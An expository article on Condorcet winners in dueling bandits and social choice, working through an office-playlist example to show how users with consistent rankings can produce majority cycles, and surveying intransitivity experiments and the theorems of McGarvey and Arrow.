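# Condorcet winners when users disagree: why a population may have no single best option

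## Pairwise comparisons and the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head comparison. The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It is now also the usual target in the part of machine learning that learns from choices between two options. If one person can rank the options, their Condorcet winner is the option they rank first. When one decision has to serve several people, each may have a different Condorcet winner, and the population as a whole may have none, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

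The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described that circle in 1785. Machine learning researchers took up the subject in 2009, when Yue, Broder and colleagues published *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, on how to find the best of several options from noisy comparisons alone. In *Generic Exploration and K-armed Voting Bandits* (2013), Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues extended the question to the preferences of "a mixed crowd".

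### Arms, users and preference matrices

Machine learning researchers call the options arms, after the levers of slot machines, and write K for the number of arms. The users are the people the choice affects. In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) give the example of background music in a shared workplace, where somebody picks a playlist for the day and everyone in the room has to listen to it. The playlists are the arms and the listeners are the users.

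People do not answer the same question the same way every time, so the theory describes a user by probabilities. The preference matrix of user d is a K × K table whose entry P_d(i,j) is the probability that user d prefers arm i when offered arms i and j. The user has to pick one, so P_d(i,j) + P_d(j,i) = 1, and P_d(i,i) is 0.5 by convention. Arm i beats arm j when P_d(i,j) is above 0.5. Ties add little complication. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that one can give each arm half a point, which on average is equivalent to tossing a coin.

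Take four playlists, A, B, C and D, and three users with these rankings:

| | Favourite | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A | D | B | C |
| User 2 | B | D | C | A |
| User 3 | C | D | A | B |

Each user's favourite beats that user's second choice with probability 0.6, the third with 0.8 and the fourth with 0.9. In every pair that leaves out the favourite, the higher-ranked arm wins with probability 0.8. That is enough to fill in all three matrices. For user 1, the probability that the arm in the row beats the arm in the column is:

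| User 1 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **C** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **D** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The population matrix is the average of the users' matrices. Its entry P(i,j) is the chance that a randomly drawn user prefers i to j. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use the same quantity for training language models, where the arms are candidate responses to a prompt and the users are annotators who pick the better of two. They add that most of the methods they survey take only this quantity as input.

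For A against B in the example, user 1 contributes 0.8, because A is the favourite and B comes third. User 2 contributes 0.1, because B is the favourite and A comes last. User 3's favourite is neither of them, but user 3 ranks A above B, which gives 0.8. So

P(A,B) = (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.57,

and A narrowly beats B in the population. The average hides a good deal. Three users who all wavered between A and B, each leaning towards A with probability 0.57, would produce the same entry as two users who clearly prefer A and one who can hardly stand it.

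The population matrix averages users' preference probabilities, so it can disagree with a head count. If users 1 and 3 preferred A to B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, two of the three users would still lean towards A. But the average would fall to 0.43 and B would beat A, because user 2 prefers B much more consistently than the other two prefer A. The average and the head count match when every user always makes the same choice between two arms. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers annotators who each have a fixed ranking, so for a given annotator every comparison of two different arms has probability 0 or 1. The population entry is then the share of annotators who rank i above j. The paper also allows groups of like-minded annotators to differ in size and weights each group by its share of the population.

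### Why there is at most one

A Condorcet winner in a preference matrix P is an arm w with P(w,j) > 1/2 for every other arm j. The definition applies to both a single user's matrix and the population matrix, and the two can give different answers. User 1's Condorcet winner is A, because A's entries against the other arms are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. By the same check, user 2's Condorcet winner is B and user 3's is C.

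A matrix can have at most one Condorcet winner. If v and w were both Condorcet winners, each would beat the other, so P(v,w) and P(w,v) would both exceed 1/2, but they must sum to 1. This proof depends on the strict inequality. Papers in this field sometimes use the looser wording "with probability at least 1/2", under which two arms that tie with each other and beat everything else would both qualify.

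The definition ignores margins. A would remain user 1's Condorcet winner even if it beat each of the other arms with probability 0.51. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) still defend the Condorcet winner as a target. They argue that if the aim is to adapt to what users prefer, it is enough that users would take the Condorcet winner over any alternative in a direct choice, and it doesn't matter how the two arms compare with other arms. This argument is persuasive for a single user but weaker for a population, since "users would take it" may then mean only that it would get slightly more than half of the votes.

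The definition does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) observe in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* that most work on learning from comparisons nevertheless assumes one does. Some of this work also assumes a complete ranking of the arms. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) considered the assumption of a Condorcet winner too strong, partly because a population's preferences may not form a ranking even when each user's preferences do.

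### The dueling bandit, round by round

The decision maker usually does not know the matrix and has to learn it by trying things out. In an ordinary bandit problem, an algorithm (the learner) picks one arm per round and receives a numerical reward for it. In a dueling bandit, each round shows two arms and reveals only which one the user preferred:

1. The learner picks two arms, i and j. It may pick the same arm twice.
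2. The user compares them. Arm i wins with probability P(i,j), whatever happened in earlier rounds.
3. The learner observes the winner and nothing else, so a round yields a single bit.
4. The learner updates its estimates and chooses the next pair, until it reaches the last round, T.

The natural estimate of P(i,j) is the share of duels between i and j that i has won so far. The number of duels needed to tell which option is preferred depends on how far P(i,j) is from one half. After t duels, Yue and colleagues put a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/t) on either side of the estimate, where δ is the tolerated chance of error. With δ at 5 percent, the margin shrinks to 0.1 after about 300 duels, which is roughly the number needed to establish that user 1 prefers A to D. For A against B, where the probability is 0.8, about 33 duels are enough. A third of the distance from one half requires nine times as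 many duels. This is awkward because, as Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, a good learner spends most of its rounds on arms that are nearly as good as the best, where each outcome is close to a coin flip.

The protocol does not specify whose preferences decide each duel. The learner estimates one person's matrix if that person answers every round, and the population matrix if a new user is drawn at random each round. In the second case, it cannot recover the individual matrices without a record of who answered. Ahmed and Ghasemi change the feedback so that every user votes on every pair. A round with three users then yields three bits, each linked to the user who gave it, and the learner can estimate each user's matrix separately. This requires the system to observe all the users' reactions to the same two arms, which suits the office playlist better than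 a search engine with millions of visitors.

### Why comparisons and not ratings

The case for comparisons is mostly practical. Yue and colleagues had in mind qualities with no natural scale, such as the taste of food, the attractiveness of a product or how good a page of search results seems. People find it hard to put a number on these qualities but can reliably say that one food tastes better than another. A search engine can even collect comparisons without asking anyone, by mixing the results of two ranking methods into one list and treating clicks as votes for one method or the other. Deb and colleagues add that ratings are inconsistent across annotators, while comparisons are cheaper to collect and more reliable.

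Although more reliable, pairwise comparisons are still noisy. Deb and colleagues cite a 2022 project to train language models on human feedback in which the labellers agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons. We cannot determine from an agreement rate alone how much of the disagreement comes from people who waver and how much from people who want different things. Comparisons also don't measure how strongly a user prefers one option. An entry of 0.9 means that a user picks one arm very consistently, but the user may still care very little about the difference.

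### Regret against a Condorcet winner

Learning has a price, because while the learner is finding out which arm is best, users have to put up with the others. Regret measures that price as the total shortfall of the arms played from a stated benchmark. The standard benchmark is the Condorcet winner, w. The shortfall of arm i is P(w,i) − 1/2, which is zero for w itself and positive for every other arm. The regret of a round in which the learner plays i and j is the average of the two shortfalls,

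r = ½ × [(P(w,i) − ½) + (P(w,j) − ½)],

and the regret of the whole run is the sum of r over all T rounds.

With user 1 as the only user, w is A, and the shortfalls are 0 for A, 0.1 for D, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. Showing B and D gives an average shortfall of (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, as does showing A and C. Only showing A against itself gives an average of 0, which is why the protocol allows an arm to duel itself. Such a duel gives the learner no new information, but it lets the learner commit to an arm once it has chosen one.

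Definitions of regret vary, and the same name can refer to different ones. Yue and colleagues add the two shortfalls instead of averaging them and call the sum strong regret, whereas Busa-Fekete and colleagues use that name for the larger of the two. Weak regret is the smaller shortfall, so showing A and C gives user 1 a weak regret of 0, while showing B and D gives 0.1. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, explain that it suits cases such as a food-delivery app, where a user is content as long as their favourite restaurant is among those shown. It is a poor fit for search results mixed from two ranking methods, because every result from the worse method takes up space that the better one could have filled.

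Yue and colleagues suggest reading regret as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best arm to the ones they got. This gives the right intuition, but the formula subtracts one half from that fraction, so a shortfall of 0.1 means that 60 percent would have preferred the best arm.

A learner that always picked both arms at random would incur an average regret of 0.2 per round for user 1, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. The first algorithm of Yue and colleagues, Interleaved Filter, has much lower regret. It takes one arm as the candidate and compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops any arm that the candidate beats with enough confidence, and replaces the candidate as soon as another arm beats it with the same confidence. Once a single arm is left, the algorithm plays it against itself for the remaining rounds. For a refined version, the expected regret grows in proportion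 to (K/ε) × log T, where ε is the shortfall of the second-best arm, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Because the growth is logarithmic, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

The guarantee assumes that the matrix gives a complete ranking of the arms and that the size of the margins fits that ranking. For instance, the best arm must beat the third-best by at least as much as it beats the second-best. Each of the three users in the example meets these conditions. Zoghi and colleagues later obtained logarithmic regret assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists, and without needing to know T in advance.

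Even that weaker condition requires a single w. Once user 1's learner plays A in every round, user 1 has no further regret, but user 2 incurs regret of 0.4 per round and user 3 incurs 0.3, measured against their own Condorcet winners. Ahmed and Ghasemi score each arm against each user's own Condorcet winner. Most papers instead use the population matrix and take its Condorcet winner as w, if one exists.

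## Why users have different Condorcet winners, and why some may have none

A population of users who disagree may or may not have a Condorcet winner, and even a single user may have none. The office playlists show how these situations differ.

### Four cases

Suppose first that all three listeners liked playlist D best, with rankings D-A-B-C, D-B-C-A and D-C-A-B and the same winning probabilities as before. D is then each user's Condorcet winner. It must also be the population's, because an average of numbers above one half is itself above one half. D beats each of the other playlists with probability 0.77. The users still disagree about the order of A, B and C, which form a majority cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. The population has a Condorcet winner despite this cycle because D beats all three.

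In the original example the users have different favourites, and the population matrix is:

| Population | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| **B** | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| **C** | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| **D** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

D is the population's Condorcet winner, although nobody ranks it first. Against A, D gets 0.4 from user 1 and 0.8 from each of users 2 and 3, for an average of 0.667. Its averages against B and C are the same. For each rival, one user slightly prefers it to D, and the other two clearly prefer D.

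The population's winner can also be the largest group's favourite rather than a compromise like this. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes 183 people who chose between five gambles, saw every pair twice and changed their minds about at most one pair. Of these, 77 percent had the same ranking and 9 percent had its exact reverse. The gamble that the 77 percent ranked first is therefore the population's winner, even though the 9 percent ranked it last.

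If the office drops D from the list, every user keeps the same favourite but the population loses its Condorcet winner. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.57. All three users have consistent rankings, so the cycle comes entirely from combining them.

A single user can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, which is harmless. If someone likes two playlists equally, and better than the rest, no arm beats every other, but either of the two will do. A cycle is more of a problem. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise, and so ignores differences of up to 3 points and decides those cases by experience. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 122 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to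 Z on experience, but Z to X on intelligence, so whoever is hired, the employer would have preferred another applicant.

A cycle can also arise without any such threshold. A listener might compare two playlists by hearing one random song from each. Suppose the songs on playlist A are worth 2, 4 and 9 points to this listener, those on B 1, 6 and 8, and those on C 3, 5 and 7. Every playlist averages 5, yet A has the better song in five of the nine possible pairings with B, B in five of nine with C, and C in five of nine with A. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, study gambles with the same property, where a person who always takes the gamble that is likelier to pay more has cyclic preferences.

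### Averages and head counts

These cases all use the population matrix, which can give a different winner from a head count. For instance, if three users prefer arm i to arm j with probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, i wins the head count, but j wins in the matrix because the average probability of preferring i is 0.40.

The average predicts how often users will choose i. If a system shows the pair to each of the three users 100 times, they will choose i about 120 times out of 300. The head count measures how many users lean towards i, counting each equally however slight the leaning.

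Which of the two to use depends on what a probability near one half means. If it means that the user hardly cares, giving that user little influence seems reasonable, and the average does this. But if it means that the user was distracted or misread the question, the average gives more influence to users who answer carefully. Comparisons alone can't show which explanation is correct.

A head count needs a record of who answered, and it also needs many more answers than an average does. By the error margin used earlier, about 300 duels are enough to establish that an average of 0.40 is below one half, but establishing that a single user's 0.55 is above one half takes about 1,200 duels with that user.

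Whether a Condorcet winner exists can depend on the choice of method. Without D, two of the three users favour A over B, two favour B over C and two favour C over A, so the head count forms a cycle, as the average does. If user 3's probability of preferring C to A falls from 0.8 to 0.55, no user's ranking changes, so the head count stays the same. But in the population matrix, A now beats C with probability 0.52 and B with probability 0.57, so A is the population's Condorcet winner.

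### What transitivity requires of a user

Ahmed and Ghasemi score arms against each user's own Condorcet winner, so they have to assume that every user has one. Psychologists have been testing a closely related assumption, transitivity, since the 1950s. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

The tests use probabilistic versions of this condition. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P_d(x,y) and P_d(y,z) are both at least one half, then P_d(x,z) is at least one half. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires P_d(x,z) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. User 1 in the playlist example satisfies both. A beats D with probability 0.6, D beats B with probability 0.8, and A beats B with probability 0.8. If A beat B with probability only 0.7, the weak condition would still hold but the strong one would fail.

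If there are no ties, weak stochastic transitivity ranks all the arms, and the top arm is the user's Condorcet winner. But a matrix can have a Condorcet winner without being transitive, because the cycle can lie beneath the winner, as it does in the population matrix above. An intransitive user is therefore a problem for the theory only if the cycle includes the user's best arms.

### Tversky's experiments

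Earlier experiments on preferences had found no significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky set out to produce some, and said he was not trying to measure how common they are. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less, with a probability 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The expected winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Cards showed the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e for its better odds.

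Tversky gave eighteen Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the expected direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. Participant 3, for instance, chose a over b in 75 percent of trials, b over c in 80 percent, c over d in 95 percent and d over e every time, but e over a in 75 percent.

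The raw proportions appear to be even stronger evidence against the assumption that everyone has a Condorcet winner, since only one of the eight participants had a gamble that beat each of the other four. But with 20 trials per pair, someone with no preference would produce an uneven split more than 80% of the time, so many of the narrow results could easily have gone the other way.

In the second experiment, 36 students chose between hypothetical college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept the 15 students who tended to ignore small differences in ability. For each of them, he spaced five new applicants to suit the threshold he had estimated from that student's choices. In the test, choices were intransitive for 30.7 percent of all triples of applicants. The expected figure was 19.9 percent under weak stochastic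 transitivity and 30.2 percent under the threshold rule. None of the students had noticed the intransitivity, and one who was shown the record said it must have been a mistake.

The pattern depended heavily on the spacing of the options. In a single session, 13 of 36 other students showed the circular pattern on the original gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky widened the steps in probability, and 8 did when he narrowed the steps in payoff.

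Tversky's explanation covers more than thresholds. He proposed that people may compare options one attribute at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or a disadvantage, and add these up. A person then prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0,

where uᵢ(x) is the value of x on attribute i and the function φᵢ gives the weight of a difference of a certain size. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this rule is transitive only if every φᵢ is linear. In that case the rule amounts to giving each option a total score and taking the higher one. If a person discounts small differences on even one attribute, there must be a cycle somewhere among the possible options. His everyday example is a car buyer who accepts one accessory after another because each adds so little to the price, and who then finds that the fully equipped car costs $504 more than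 the basic model and would rather have the basic model.

The proof concerns all the options that could exist, but the K arms on offer may not include a cycle. A cycle is most likely when the arms form a series of small steps, such as versions of a product that each cost slightly more and do slightly more than the last.

### One person with several rankings

Tversky's results became a standard reference for irrational choice, but he used the usual chi-square test, which is not valid for a hypothesis that consists of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one of the violations remained significant (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011, *Transitivity of Preferences*).

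They illustrate their own, more fundamental objection with a student who asks his advisor to choose between two of three meeting places, 30 times for each pair. She chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. The advisor always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent within each day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

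People whose rankings change like this must still obey a constraint called the triangle inequality:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The limit holds because a person who currently ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. If the first two rankings are both common, they must often occur together, so x must often rank above z. The advisor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Participant 3's choices in Tversky's first experiment are well outside it. Participant 3 always chose d over e and chose e over a in 75 percent of trials, so they should have chosen d over a at least 75 percent of the time, but they did so in only 40 percent of trials.

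For five options, the choices fit some mixture of consistent rankings exactly when they satisfy all the triangle inequalities. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's eight participants, only participant 3 violated the inequalities significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three kinds of gambles: modern equivalents of Tversky's, gambles with equal expected winnings, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Every student saw each pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices significantly violated the inequalities, and both came from the same student.

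This is good evidence that most people are not confused about what they want. It is less helpful for a dueling bandit, because the advisor can be rational and still have no Condorcet winner. Her preference matrix still has each place beating the next with probability 2/3, so an algorithm would need the day as well as the matrix to identify her favourite arm.

Birnbaum objects that the triangle inequality can also miss real cycles. A person whose choices cycle in one direction in 66 of 100 rounds of questions, and in the opposite direction in the other 34, satisfies the inequality. That person's choice proportions are practically the same as those of someone who switches between three consistent rankings. The distinction matters to psychologists, but the matrix has no Condorcet winner in either case.

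Another of his findings is a bigger problem for the theory of dueling bandits, which assumes that a user's probabilities stay the same from round to round. He compared the 18 students' answers across the 20 repetitions and found that, for 15 of them, repetitions that were further apart agreed less. Their preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment, so even a matrix estimated from one person may be an average over preferences that changed.

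Researchers still disagree about how common genuine cycles are. Birnbaum cites an estimate of about 1 percent of participants for one set of three gambles, and *Risky decision making* (2016) lists several studies that failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of the gambling task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

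*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to test whether cycles are only noise. People choose more slowly, and make more mistakes, between options they like about equally. If cycles were only noise, most of them should therefore include at least one slow choice. In an existing data set with 60 participants, the average participant violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21 percent of the possible cycles, and 54 percent of these violations consisted entirely of fast choices. In another, with 30 participants, the corresponding figures were 15 and 90 percent.

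They also apply a stricter test, which counts a preference for x over y as established only if x is chosen more often than y within every time limit, however short. At least one participant passed this test for all three preferences in a cycle, with choice shares of 65, 90 and 60 percent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that no combination of noise and transitive preferences could explain such a case. Their argument relies on the assumption, which is well supported, that response times get steadily shorter as preferences get stronger.

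The dispute is mostly about gambles that trade a little money for a little probability in even steps, where Tversky's theory predicts intransitive preferences. For arms that differ in less regular ways, it seems reasonable to assume that a person has a Condorcet winner, apart from ties and changes of mood. The evidence supports this assumption much less strongly when a "user" is really several people.

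### When a user is a group of people

A system may treat a group of people as one user, for example when a household shares an account or a company knows its customers only as segments. Ahmed and Ghasemi mention a restaurant that chooses a discounted dish of the week for customer segments with different tastes. The group's preference matrix is the average of its members' matrices, so it can contain a majority cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. A household made up of users 1, 2 and 3, for instance, has no Condorcet winner among playlists A, B and C. This case is mathematically the same as the advisor's, since three people with one ranking each can produce the same matrix as one person with three rankings.

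Regenwetter and colleagues also warn other psychologists that the majority choices in a sample can match a circular pattern perfectly even though nobody in the sample chooses that way. Matrices without a Condorcet winner also occur in applications. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) found no Condorcet winner in a comparison matrix they built from a Microsoft web-search data set.

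Whether a group has a Condorcet winner depends partly on how the system forms the group. If all members share a Condorcet winner, the group has it too. Suppose instead that only a fraction q of members share one, and that each of them picks it over any rival with probability at least p. The group then picks it over any rival with probability at least q × p, so it is guaranteed to win if q × p is above one half. If these members always pick their favourite (p = 1), a bare majority is enough. If p = 0.6, the narrowest margin for a favourite in the playlist example, the guarantee requires q to be above five sixths. Grouping people by age or postcode doesn't guarantee a winner, because the members may not share a favourite.

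Asking the same question twice can show whether a group is mixed. Birnbaum reports a study in which 327 people chose between the same two gambles on two occasions. About two thirds of the answers were for the safer gamble. If each person had chosen it with that probability each time, about 146 people would have switched, but only 71 did. Much of the variation therefore came from differences between people. A system that links answers from the same person can run this check on each of its groups and split up those whose members are far more consistent than the group's overall split would predict.

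## Why majority preferences can run in a circle

Without playlist D, the three listeners in the office rank the remaining playlists as follows:

| | Favourite | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A | B | C |
| User 2 | B | C | A |
| User 3 | C | A | B |

As before, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1.7/3, or about 0.567. Condorcet's paradox is a majority cycle that occurs even though each user's ranking is consistent.

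The paradox looks less contradictory once we see that each majority consists of different users. Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) stresses in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that a cycle always involves at least three different majorities with no member common to all of them. Any two majorities of the same group overlap, and anyone in both of the first two must prefer A to C. But only user 1 belongs to both here, and users 2 and 3 outvote user 1 when the choice is between A and C.

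### What a cycle leaves undefined

Each of the three playlists loses to one of the others, so there is no best arm, and the usual formula for regret has no benchmark.

No ranking agrees with every majority, either. Of the six ways to rank three playlists, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each agree with two of the three majorities, and the other three agree with only one. The best available rankings are therefore the users' own, and comparing the margins does not help choose among them.

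A group can still reach a decision by voting on two options at a time and putting the winner against the next option. English-speaking legislatures generally handle amendments this way. Suppose each listener votes for the playlist they prefer. If the office starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A, and if it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The last playlist to enter always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. If D were on the list, the order would not matter, because D would win its first vote and every vote after that.

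Listeners who know the order in advance can change the result by voting against their own preferences. When A meets B first, the final winner is C, user 1's least favourite. But if user 1 votes for B in the first round, B goes through and beats C, so user 1 gets their second choice instead of their third.

A sequence of majority votes can even end with an option that everyone ranks below another option on the list. Miller has an example that fits the office exactly if we add a playlist E that all three listeners rank immediately below C. User 2's ranking, for instance, becomes B-C-E-A. The office first votes on B against C, and B wins. A then beats B, and E beats A because users 2 and 3 prefer it. The office ends up with E, although all three listeners prefer C.

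Learning algorithms that assume a ranking have a similar problem. Suppose the basic version of Interleaved Filter, which tests one candidate arm at a time against the rest, starts with A as the candidate. If it first establishes that A beats B, it drops B, then C beats A and is the last arm left. If it first establishes that C beats A, C becomes the candidate and then loses to B. The two comparisons are equally close, so chance decides which finishes first. Barring statistical errors, the algorithm settles on B or C, never the arm it started with, and plays it for the rest of the run.

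### McGarvey's theorem

Majority preferences can form messier patterns than the office cycle even when every user's own ranking is consistent. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, McGarvey (1953) proved that, for any number of options, one can choose the winner of each pair freely, and some group of voters with consistent rankings will have majorities that match those choices.

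The proof constructs a population by adding two voters for each pair of arms. If arm i should beat arm j, the first voter ranks i first, j second and then the other arms in some order. The second voter ranks the other arms first, in the reverse order, followed by i and then j. Both voters prefer i to j. They disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Once every pair has its two voters, each intended winner is ahead by exactly two votes.

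For the cycle in the office, the recipe gives:

| Intended result | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A-B-C | C-A-B |
| B beats C | B-C-A | A-B-C |
| C beats A | C-A-B | B-C-A |

Each listener's ranking appears twice, so McGarvey's six voters are simply two copies of the office.

With K arms, the recipe needs K(K−1) voters. Ten arms need 90 voters, who decide every pair by 46 votes to 44. At the error margin used earlier, a learner would need about 24,000 duels to determine which arm the majority prefers in just one of these pairs.

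Later proofs need fewer voters. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reviews them. Stearns showed in 1959 that K+2 voters are enough for any pattern on K options, and Erdős and Moser brought the number down to the order of K/log K in 1964. A committee of fixed size can't produce every pattern once there are enough options. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) studies how many options that takes. Three voters can produce any pattern on seven options but not every pattern on eight. Five voters can produce any pattern on twelve options but not every pattern on 22.

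The problem also arises under voting rules other than simple majority. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extends the theorem to a wide class of them, provided that each individual has little voting power.

McGarvey's theorem implies that cycles in majority preferences are no evidence that individual users are inconsistent. It also implies that, without further assumptions about the users, a learner who knows that A beats B and B beats C can't infer whether A beats C. An algorithm that skips this last comparison because it assumes the options form a ranking may get the result wrong.

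### How large the majorities can be

The sizes of the majorities do carry information. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps of a cycle, A over B, B over C and C over A. If every user always follows a ranking, the average over users therefore satisfies

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality from the discussion of individual choices, with 1 − P(C,A) in place of P(A,C). Three win probabilities of 0.7 add up to 2.1, so they cannot come from averaging rankings. If all three are equal, they can be at most two thirds, which the office would reach if its listeners never wavered. With their actual probabilities, the sum is 1.7. A learner can also use the inequality to bound the probabilities for pairs it hasn't tested. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, then A must beat C with probability at least 0.8.

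The limit applies to shares of the population, not to the number of votes by which an option wins. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) restates Debord's theorem that leads can be any size, as long as they are all even or, if there are no ties, all odd. For example, A could lead B by 1,000 votes, B could lead C by 1,000 and C could lead A by 1,000. This takes at least 3,000 voters, and with exactly 3,000, each option wins its comparison with two-thirds of the vote.

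Users whose preferences fluctuate can still obey the limit. In a common type of model, a user's valuation of each arm varies, and the user picks whichever arm is worth more at that moment. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak (1960) with showing that such a model is equivalent to a mixture of rankings. The listener who judged playlists by one random song from each fits this model, and the three wins of 5/9 in that listener's cycle add up to about 1.67, which is within the limit.

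But some kinds of wavering break the limit. Suppose user 1 prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability only 0.6. A is this user's Condorcet winner, and the preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the probabilities around the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. If users 2 and 3 have the same pattern starting from B and from C, the population has a cycle in which each option beats the next with probability about 0.73. If every user satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, the sum can't exceed 2.

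Three reliable wins of 0.7 could therefore mean that some users choose in a way that no mixture of rankings can explain, or simply that different people answered the three questions. If the morning shift compares A with B and the evening shift compares B with C, the probabilities don't describe a single population and the inequality doesn't apply.

Longer cycles can have larger majorities at each step, since a ranking can agree with all the steps but one. Ten users whose rankings are rotations of each other can produce a cycle of ten arms with a 90 percent majority at every step. But Miller notes that, when there are no ties, the arms in any long cycle also contain a cycle of three, where the two-thirds limit applies. So if users choose according to rankings and every pairwise majority is larger than two thirds, there can be no cycle, and the population must have a Condorcet winner.

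Most patterns on a few arms can get close to this threshold. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan cite Shepardson and Tovey's result that any pattern with up to seven arms and at least one cycle can have a two-thirds majority on every pair. Some patterns on eight arms allow no more than 65 percent. For large numbers of arms, there are restrictions besides those on sets of three, and a manageable complete list of them appears to be out of reach, according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022).

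### Arrow's theorem

One response to a cycle is to look for a better way of combining rankings than majority rule. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem restricts what such a method can achieve. It concerns rules that take everyone's ranking and return a collective ranking, possibly with ties. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) give four conditions for such a rule in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*:

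- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a collective ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers i to j, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of i and j depends only on how individuals rank i against j.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always appear in the collective ranking.

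With at least two individuals and three options, no rule satisfies all four.

Majority rule satisfies the last three conditions. If everyone prefers i to j, so does a majority. The vote between i and j depends only on how users rank those two, and any two users can outvote the third. Majority rule fails unrestricted domain, because the office's three rankings produce a cycle instead of a collective ranking.

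A standard proof of the theorem uses the same three rankings. Suppose users 1 and 3 get their way whenever they agree. Both prefer A to B, so the collective ranking must put A above B. If it also puts A above C, user 1 has prevailed over the other two, who prefer C to A. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so user 3 has prevailed over the other two, who prefer B to C. Independence and unanimity then imply that a person who prevails alone on one pair does so on every pair, and is therefore a dictator. In a larger population, the proof starts with the group of all users, who get their way by unanimity, and repeats the argument to shrink that group to one person. Majority rule has no dictator, but for these three rankings it produces a cycle instead of a collective ranking.

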